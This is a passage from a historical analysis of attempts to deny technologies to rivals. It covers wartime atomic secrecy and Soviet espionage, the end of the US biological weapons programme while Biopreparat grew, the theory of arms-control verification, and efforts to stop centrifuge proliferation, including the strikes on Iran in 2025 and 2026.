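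Secrecy did hide the size of the American programme. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, describes how Germany asked a spy in early 1945 where the Americans made heavy water. The spy was really working for the FBI, and whoever wrote the questions evidently did not know that the United States had already built enormous graphite reactors. Wellerstein also finds that German scientists were partly responsible for their own ignorance, because they believed they were well ahead and did not check.

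### Flerov's letter and the Soviet spies

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that nobody seemed to be publishing on fission, which the Germans had missed. No one abroad was citing his published discovery that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. He concluded that the Americans must be working on fission in secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort.

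Flerov had drawn the right conclusion from journals in a library, but Stalin's intelligence services already knew it from better evidence. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union, had sent them a summary of the MAUD report, in which a British committee found that a uranium bomb was feasible. By early 1942 several agents had reported that Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on one.

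The spies' technical information mattered more. Soviet physicists had assessed graphite correctly but had considered only uranium mixed evenly with graphite, which would need uranium enriched in the rare form uranium-235. In March 1943 they learned from espionage that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium. They had not seen the importance of McMillan and Abelson's letter until then, though it had been in libraries for nearly three years.

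Later reports included detailed designs for the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. One Soviet estimate put the spies' material at 10,000 typed pages in total. Ord reports that people often estimate the spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, though he says it is impossible to know. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test, so without spies it might have tested one in 1950 or 1951.

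The two-year estimate rests mainly on the Soviets having learned about the plutonium route in March 1943, rather than in August 1945 from the American announcements. But they were also short of uranium, and Igor Kurchatov, the head of their programme, thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. Stolen designs would have saved less time where a uranium shortage was holding up the work.

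### Faster work behind closed doors

The United States restricted publication to slow a rival while its own programme accelerated. Its first payment for uranium research, in February 1940, was $6,000. By November 1941 it had approved 16 projects worth about $300,000. The programme cost about $15 million in the three years to September 1942, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. A government can therefore closely control what its scientists publish without slowing their work.

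Some of the secrecy accidentally slowed the Americans. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the Uranium Committee, received the MAUD report and filed it without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had replied.

Estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need help to explain why the spending rose so steeply.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Uranium needed |
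|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie | 44 tons, or 13 tons with a layer to reflect neutrons back |
| February 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in Britain | A pound or two |
| July 1941 | The MAUD report | 10 kg |
| August 1945 | Actual amount in the Hiroshima bomb | 64 kg, though less would have worked |

The estimated amount of uranium needed for a bomb fell enormously in 1940, when Frisch and Peierls considered a different design that used nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons. They sent their result to the British government instead of a journal. Their figure was too low, but by 1942 few people in the programme doubted that an aircraft could carry an atomic bomb.

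Emery-Xu and colleagues use these estimates to illustrate rising decisiveness, which in their model gives states more reason to cut corners. In 1939 nobody could tell whether extra effort would bring a bomb closer, but by 1942 the effort had an obvious use. They also treat the open publication of 1939 and 1940 as a sign that scientists cared more about safety than about winning. The physicists' accounts do not support this. Fermi and Joliot-Curie published on principle and to get credit, while Szilard, who was the most afraid of a bomb, wanted both secrecy and speed.

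Teller's fear about the nuclear test is a better example of caution giving way. He worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations. The calculations showed that ignition was very unlikely. He and his colleagues still worried, but the test went ahead in July 1945.

Germany's secrecy also motivated the Americans. In April 1940 the Uranium Committee discussed a report that Germany had set aside much of a Berlin institute for uranium research. The Americans did little spying on the German project until late in the war, so for years they had to assume it was going well. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

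### How long the secrets lasted

Secrecy gained no time on the discovery of fission neutrons, because the French would not withhold their papers. On the idea of plutonium, it gained about two months over Germany and nearly three years over the Soviet Union. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough. The four years between the first American and Soviet bombs are a poor measure of what secrecy gained, because the Soviet Union also had to recover from an invasion, find uranium and build the plants.

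A study by Katja Grace found that Szilard's efforts to keep fission research unpublished had limited or ambiguous success at best, though they probably helped bring about the later censorship (cited in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

The bombing of Hiroshima showed other governments that an atomic bomb could be built, which was the secret that mattered most to them. The Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. Six days after the bombing, the US government released the Smyth Report, partly to tell scientists what they could discuss and what they still had to keep secret. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the next version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the omission, and learned that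 the problem was important.

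## Biological weapons: the United States stops and the Soviet Union does not

In 1969 the United States publicly gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. This was much rarer than what the physicists did in 1940, when they stopped publishing but worked faster than before. Biological weapons spread microbes such as anthrax bacteria, or toxins that living things make, to kill or disable people, animals or crops. Within about two years of the American decision, the Soviet Union had secretly decided to build what became the largest biological weapons programme in history.

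### Why Nixon ended the American programme

The American decision to end its biological weapons programme began with criticism of the Vietnam War, and in particular of the use of tear gas and herbicides. In April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected more criticism. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the documents that followed. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, sent his former colleague Henry Kissinger, now President Nixon's national security adviser, studies arguing that biological weapons were very risky and of little military use. The president's scientific advisers recommended destroying the stocks, and Laird wanted to keep only defensive research.

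Nixon announced his decision on 25 November, warning that biological weapons might cause global epidemics. He also wanted the credit, and the next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have done it.

Nixon's order, the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and limited future work to defence, such as vaccines. It still allowed research into offensive methods where scientists needed it to plan a defence. Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation. In February 1970 he renounced toxins too, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of making them.

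The Army destroyed its stocks, including 220 pounds of anthrax, in 1971 and 1972 while reporters watched. The Defense Department planned to cut its biological research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million and to hand its laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland to the health department. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) disobeyed the order and kept a small collection that included 100 grams of anthrax. Senate investigators exposed the collection in 1975. Apart from that, the United States dismantled its offensive programme in about three years.

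### A treaty without inspectors

In 1969 Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention with the United States. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons.

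According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the two governments removed a ban on research and a system of inspections from the British draft. Allowing research makes cheating harder to recognise, because a laboratory that develops an anthrax vaccine has a legitimate reason to grow anthrax. Without inspections, nobody has a right to check what a laboratory is doing. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

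### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s its programme was stagnating. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives two probable reasons. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary. Soviet biology was also backward, because until 1964 the government had suppressed genetics in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Igor Domaradskij, who later worked in the programme, claimed that the military had considered closing it.

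Yuri Ovchinnikov, a talented biochemist with good Communist Party connections, helped to save the Soviet program. He argued that the new molecular biology could produce better weapons and that the Americans would probably use it that way. Soviet biologists were following Western research closely. One of his colleagues recalled how a paper in *Nature* on American scientists' isolation of a set of bacterial genes had caught his attention. It appeared on 22 November 1969, three days before Nixon's announcement.

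In 1971 a secret edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that would develop weapons under the cover of making medicines. It started work in 1973, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons*. Its scientists wanted bacteria that would resist antibiotics, defeat vaccines and escape detection. In 1974, before the Asilomar meeting, American biologists voluntarily deferred some experiments, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

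American restraint therefore did not slow the underlying science. Nixon ended weapons work, but civilian laboratories in the West went on inventing and publishing the techniques that Biopreparat needed. Soviet scientists also learned from the abandoned American programme. Leitenberg writes that almost all their lines of research followed American work from before 1969, and that the Defense Department had carelessly published technical details of its biological bomblets.

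Estimates of the programme's staff differ widely. The Federation of American Scientists gives 25,000 to 32,000. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, gives 65,000, including support staff. Russia still classifies most of the records, so any figure for the budget would be a guess.

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, including seven or eight plants that could together have begun making thousands of tons of material within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. Genetic engineering had justified the expansion, but after almost 20 years the stockpiles still consisted of strains that had not been genetically engineered.

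### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

Western governments knew very little of this. An official American review in February 1971 called intelligence on the Soviet and Chinese programmes inadequate and recommended giving the subject higher priority.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city in the Urals. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists, including Meselson, thought plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. His team identified at least 66 deaths. Emery-Xu and colleagues misdate the accident to April 1982 and put the toll at over 100, well above the team's count.

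Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 (in October according to Leitenberg, in March according to Zilinskas). Ken Alibek, a more senior Biopreparat official, left for the United States in 1992. Only their accounts revealed the programme's full scale, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Soviet Union had kept the West uncertain for about 17 years after signing the treaty.

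Western governments knew about the programme but could not end it. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Soviet documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the weapons, but he denied they existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued until March of that year and promised to abolish it, but he then left the same officers in charge.

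In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military biological sites to American and British visitors, but the talks on how to do this collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders and that nobody abroad could tell what happened in them. The United States and the European Union had more success with the civilian sites. They paid to convert many of them to ordinary research and business, and their officials could then see what the staff were doing.

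### Why the Soviet Union carried on

One explanation is that Soviet leaders didn't believe Nixon. When the Soviet health minister visited Fort Detrick in August 1972, he complained that the tour was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists at secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Nixon's allowance for some offensive research made this easier to believe. So did the CIA's hidden stock, although it became known too late to have influenced the original Soviet decision.

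Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had stopped, but may not have passed this on. Soviet intelligence often exaggerated American strength to the generals, which helped them get money for new weapons. People lower down could still have sincerely feared American competition. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists put performance ahead of safety partly because they feared the United States would catch up, although it had already left the race.

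American deception may have contributed to Soviet disbelief that the United States had stopped. From 1965 the FBI and the Army gave Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they sent messages through a double agent claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA did not learn of this until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

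Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They also wrote that it may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg concluded, from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both judgements could be right, since a government that had already decided to cheat might still make more anthrax if it thought the Americans were making it too. The Communist Party documents that researchers have obtained do not mention the false messages, but they date only from 1986 onwards.

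Institutional interest better explains the decision itself. Soviet biologists needed money to rebuild their field after Lysenko. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though Zilinskas admits that the remark may be apocryphal. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the biological weapons programme, needed a reason to keep it going when other officers thought it useless. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, took little interest in military questions and left them largely to the defence ministry.

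Most of this evidence comes from Biopreparat scientists, who were not senior enough to see how the leadership made its decisions. Pasechnik, for instance, only heard from friends about the memorandum in which Ovchinnikov reportedly proposed the new programme. But the scientists' accounts agree with one another, and they explain why the programme grew just when new techniques became available.

Cheating was much less risky because the work was easy to hide, though that doesn't explain why anyone wanted the weapons. Vaccine plants and medical institutes provided good cover, and no inspector could ask to see them. If Soviet leaders had expected to be caught within a year or two, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov would have found it harder to make their case.

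### What restraint cost the United States

The United States lost very little militarily by ending its biological weapons program. It already had nuclear weapons to deter or answer a biological attack. According to Leitenberg, Soviet bombers equipped to spread microbes could not have reached any part of the continental United States except Alaska. The Federation of American Scientists lists long-range missiles among the Soviet means of delivery, but Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile.

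Some people had thought the weapons useful. In 1964 a retired general who had led the American programme claimed that spraying the Soviet Union with the bacteria that cause brucellosis could stop an invasion of Western Europe. Brucellosis usually takes weeks to make people ill, so any effect on an invasion would have been slow.

The more serious danger was to NATO troops in Europe, who might have faced weapons that their governments knew little about. They needed vaccines, masks and detectors, and the United States had cut the research budget that might have provided better ones. An American stock of anthrax would not have protected them. Bad intelligence and weak defences would probably have caused more deaths than the lack of biological weapons to retaliate with. Nobody can test that judgement, since the Soviet Union never used its weapons against NATO.

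Because the United States gave up so little, the case is weak evidence of whether a government would give up something it considered decisive. Nixon never considered giving up nuclear weapons in the same way. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control works most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. They also quote James Morrow's study of how states obeyed the laws of war: "Unilateral restraint is rare."

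The case fits the claim that a state controls its own programme more easily than a rival's. The United States ended its own programme in about three years but could not reliably end the Soviet one in more than twenty. For most of that time, however, it barely tried, because it did not know how large the Soviet programme was or even whether it still existed.

### Why inspections are hard to agree on

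A treaty can bind a distrusted rival only if other countries have a good chance of detecting a violation. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to such monitoring because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal military secrets unrelated to the treaty. This argument has since been applied to AI in War on the Rocks.

In their model, state B could build a forbidden weapon and state A wants to prevent it. In each period B can spend k on a secret attempt, which succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, A detects the attempt with probability τ. A treaty that relies on A's own spies and satellites can work if

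δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, so it is the most that A can offer B for complying. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished B. The factor δ, slightly below 1, makes future gains count for less than present ones. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

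A needs better monitoring when the forbidden weapon is more valuable. Suppose δ is 0.95, λ and k are both 0.1, and S is 2. A needs at least a 39 per cent chance of detecting cheating in each period if G is 10, and at least a 61 per cent chance if G is 14.

If A's spies and satellites are not good enough, B can let inspectors in. But inspectors may also learn where B is weak, which makes it more tempting for A to attack or build more weapons. A treaty is possible only if some level of openness is high enough to deter B from cheating but low enough that A would not exploit what it learns. If inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon was.

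Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq, where UN inspectors looked for forbidden weapons after the Gulf War of 1991. Saddam Hussein obstructed them even after he had suspended his weapons programmes in the mid-1990s. He was protecting his palaces and bodyguards, with good reason, because the CIA had placed agents among the inspectors while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons. He had in fact hidden most of his biological programme earlier, and outsiders discovered it only when his son-in-law defected, just as they had learned about Biopreparat from a defector.

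Biological weapons combine both difficulties. A can't tell a weapons plant from a vaccine factory by satellite, so it needs inspectors. They would have to enter pharmaceutical companies and military laboratories, which have legitimate secrets to protect. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that governments do not want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses of a technology. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add monitoring to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Bush administration doubted that monitoring would catch cheats and feared that it would expose business secrets and interfere with defensive research.

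The theory explains the Soviet refusal of inspections less well. Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of the programme in 1971, so they had a simpler reason to keep inspectors out. Under this theory, it is also odd that the two sides signed a treaty when nobody could check compliance. The most likely reason is that the United States gave up nothing by signing, because Nixon had already ended the American programme.

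In May 1972, weeks after the Biological Weapons Convention, the same two governments signed SALT I, a treaty they could verify. It was the first agreement to limit their long-range nuclear missiles, and it covered missiles in fixed silos, which each side could count from space. Talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites. SALT I limited the number of missiles more than the pace of their development, since it did not stop either side from putting several warheads on each missile.

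Mobile missiles were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States demanded the right to inspect any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. For the 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators instead proposed that inspectors watch only one factory, using a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing how the permitted ones worked. No similar sensor would work at a biological plant, because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine one month and for a weapon the next.

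## Uranium centrifuges: efforts to stop other states from building them

Uranium plants that use gas centrifuges are harder to identify by satellite than missile silos because they can look like any other factory. The United States has tried to keep centrifuges from other countries since the 1950s. Along with its allies, it has used secrecy, export controls, diplomacy, bombing and almost certainly sabotage. The centrifuge is therefore a long-running test of many ways to deny a technology to other states.

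### What a centrifuge does

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium as a gas, which separates out the more common uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through many of them. Most power reactors run on uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent.

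Older plants used gaseous diffusion, which required huge buildings and vast amounts of electricity. A centrifuge plant needs a small fraction of the power and fits into a modest building.

Centrifuges also make fuel for civilian reactors. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, point out that a plant built to fuel one commercial reactor could instead make enough uranium for dozens of bombs a year. Inspectors may see nothing illegal until a government decides to switch. Analysts therefore watch a country's *breakout time*, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, though building the bomb itself takes longer.

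### A gentlemen's agreement

In 1954 Brazil asked to buy three small centrifuges from a firm in West Germany, which the Allies still occupied. The machines would have taken many years to make enough uranium for a bomb, but the US State Department opposed the sale as "contrary to U.S. interests" (Burr 2015, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*). The refusal only delayed Brazil, which had bought some centrifuges by 1960.

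By then the technology was improving quickly. While a prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, the Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe had helped develop a simple, reliable centrifuge. In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited him to reproduce it at the University of Virginia. A team of at most 15 people at Union Carbide, a commission contractor, then took only 15 months to learn to make centrifuges and run a connected group of them.

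Union Carbide also estimated how long other countries would need to produce bomb-grade uranium with centrifuges. National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) gives the original estimates and the company's revisions of 1964, in years:

| Type of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of US work | 1964, with knowledge of US work |
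|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 | About 9 | About 7 |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8, with foreign help | Not possible | About 9, with foreign advisers and equipment |

The last two columns amount to one contractor's guess that secrecy would delay an industrial country by about three years and an intermediate one by about two.

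In 1960 the United States asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their latest centrifuge research. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought it might be almost impossible to control the secret but that "it is worth trying". West German officials worried that their neighbours would suspect a weapons programme, and were furious when the talks leaked to a trade publication. British experts pointed out that anyone could still build inefficient centrifuges from published research. The four governments still reached what officials later called a gentlemen's agreement. By late 1966 only 495 Americans had clearance for centrifuge secrets, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion.

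The agreement was not meant to stop the European allies from developing the technology themselves, and they did so because they wanted commercial plants that would free them from buying American enriched uranium. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* recounts that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and that their industrial partners founded a joint company, Urenco, the next year. The United States had persuaded its allies to keep the secret from others, but more people now knew it.

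### Khan's blueprints

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for Urenco in the Netherlands. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, he copied centrifuge blueprints and took them to Pakistan. He and his associates bought parts and equipment through secret networks of suppliers in Europe and elsewhere. They built an enrichment plant at Kahuta, which produced the material for Pakistan's first bomb.

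The National Security Archive calls the American effort to stop Pakistan's programme half-hearted, because Cold War priorities came first. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan resistance. Pakistan's success therefore does not show that determined opposition would have failed.

Khan then sold the technology to other states. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987, Libya bought from him later, and North Korea also got help. Iraq turned him down because it feared a trap. In 2003 Britain and the United States persuaded Muammar Gaddafi to give up Libya's programme, and most of the equipment went to the United States.

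Some specialists doubt that Khan's early customers gained much, because the first goods he sent Iran were of poor quality. Burr reports that people still dispute whether those goods gave Iran a meaningful head start. Even so, Khan, a single well-placed employee, had undone an arrangement among four governments, much as Klaus Fuchs had undone the wartime secrecy around the atomic bomb.

### How many countries managed without help

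In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. He based this on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and on formerly secret British and American studies. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

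Summaries of his results differ slightly. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) refers to 21 programmes, and to 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with modest technical resources. On either count, about two-thirds succeeded largely on their own.

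Kemp thinks technology stopped being a serious barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, when ordinary manufacturing became good enough to make a basic centrifuge. States still had to know how to run a research programme. Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed mainly because their institutions were too weak, though export controls made those weaknesses worse.

Kemp's sample contains only countries that tried to build centrifuges, so it can't show how many others were discouraged by export controls. It also includes rich industrial states such as Italy and Sweden, whose success is weak evidence about poorer ones. Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. They make advanced centrifuges harder to obtain and force a country to spend time solving problems it could have avoided with imported parts. His evidence suggests that withholding centrifuge technology now delays a determined government but rarely stops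 it.

### Iran before the strikes

Iran did not test its first complete group of 164 connected centrifuges until April 2006, 19 years after it received Khan's blueprints. Union Carbide had expected even a non-industrial country with foreign help to make bomb-grade uranium in about nine years. Export controls probably explain part of the difference, since Iran had to buy many parts secretly or learn to make them. But Iran was also at war with Iraq until 1988, and it suspended enrichment from late 2003 to early 2006 during negotiations. No one can separate the effect of the controls from these other causes with confidence.

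In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted responsibility. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

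Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in June 2012. But Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, used IAEA inspectors' reports in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) to argue that Iran's enrichment capacity had kept growing and that the worm had at most slowed its expansion for a while. Other people can check her evidence, whereas the officials relied on unpublished intelligence and belonged to the government that had reportedly run the operation.

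Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration said this lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, calculated that it would be about three months, which would have made the agreement almost worthless by this measure.

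Iran kept to the limits from January 2016 until mid-2019. President Trump had withdrawn from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran responded by exceeding one limit after another. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran's breakout time was about 12 days. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at probably less than a week.

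For three and a half years, by official estimates, the agreement kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. It did so without destroying a plant, and inspectors could see whether Iran was complying. But it depended on the consent of both the Iranian and US governments, so a change of US president was enough to end it.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant whose location outsiders knew. Estimates of the delay varied enormously:

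| Who made the estimate | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a preliminary assessment | June 2025 | A delay of a few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 2025 | Iran could resume some enrichment within months |
| Spokesman for the US Defense Department | July 2025 | A delay of one to two years, probably closer to two |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | A delay of many years |
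| US intelligence agencies, in a later assessment | After June 2025 | Nine months to a year to build a bomb, up from three to six months |

Some of the disagreement arises because the sources are measuring different things. Grossi was describing when Iran could start enriching again, while the Defense Department's spokesman meant the whole programme. The last row comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters, according to Mint's *US intelligence finds Iran’s nuclear weapon development timeline unchanged*, and implies a delay of about six months. Israel National News' *US report* calls the figure in that row breakout time, but it covers building the bomb as well as making the material.

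These figures are estimates of how long Iran would take if it decided to build a bomb. Iran denies wanting one, and US intelligence agencies believe it ended its organised weapons programme in 2003.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, partly to stop Iran from getting a bomb, and their first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After two months of war, US intelligence still thought Iran needed nine months to a year to build one. The American attacks had mostly hit conventional military and industrial targets, and Iran still had its highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA thought was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. A White House spokeswoman replied that the war had destroyed the arms industry that Iran used to shield its nuclear work.

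The strikes also deprived outsiders of most of their knowledge of the programme. IAEA inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025, but by November 2026 they had not returned to any of the bombed sites. They could not account for 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained any nuclear material. Estimates of the delay are therefore much less certain than they would have been before the attacks.

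There is some evidence that the damage has lasted. In October 2026 Grossi said he had seen no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Iran might have abandoned the sites, or it might be waiting for the war to end or working elsewhere.

Iran has said it will not let inspectors into the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and the United States meets its conditions. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. When the State Department offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran called the offer an attempt to turn inspectors into spies. The CIA had done this with some of the inspectors in Iraq.

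Military pressure had not produced a settlement either. In July 2026 US intelligence judged further strikes unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News's *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

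The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June, but the memorandum collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz, which once carried about a fifth of the world's oil. As of 1 December, ships were still hitting mines there, and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports.

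### Why so few states have nuclear weapons

Denial looks much more effective when judged by the number of nuclear-armed states than by the spread of centrifuges. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them in 2026, although around 30 have at least explored the idea. This is the best evidence against the second half of the claim, that a state cannot readily stop a rival from developing a technology.

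In *Nuclear Politics* (2017), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that a state builds the bomb only if it has both a reason and an opportunity. It has a reason if it faces a serious threat and has no reliable ally to protect it. It has an opportunity if its own forces or an ally's protection can deter an attack while it is building the bomb. Most countries lack a reason. Weak countries without protectors may have one, but their enemies can attack before they finish building a bomb.

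An ally can prevent proliferation by offering protection or by threatening to withdraw it. In the mid-1970s South Korea had a secret weapons programme and wanted to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials warned that this would endanger the whole security relationship, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. The United States had to intervene twice in Taiwan. It forced Taiwan to stop suspicious work in 1977, then discovered in the 1980s that the work had resumed. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been a CIA informant left for the United States, and Washington made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor.

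Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the greatest successes are hard to see, because countries that depend on the United States have rarely started weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when American law began to threaten them with sanctions. The countries that went ahead anyway had less to lose, so people mostly notice the sanctions that failed.

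*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* applies similar reasoning to civilian nuclear power. Many of the countries now developing it, such as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, are in unstable regions and may have reasons to want weapons. But a country with a civilian programme attracts more scrutiny and has more to lose from sanctions.

Jenkins gives more credit to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, whose members other than the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. He counts nine members that did secret nuclear work or were suspected of it, and says that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a bomb. The count seems to leave out North Korea, which belonged to the treaty until 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Jenkins also thinks that most members stay in the treaty out of self-interest, because they do not want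 an arms race with their neighbours. If he is right, few countries have nuclear weapons partly because others chose not to build them, and denial deserves less of the credit.

Most of the clear successes also involved allies. The United States could threaten to withdraw protection from South Korea, where it had troops, and from Taiwan, which needed its support against China. It can't use this threat against rivals because it doesn't protect them. Debs and Monteiro's argument does apply to weak rivals, but stopping them depends on a credible threat of war.

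### What happened after Osirak

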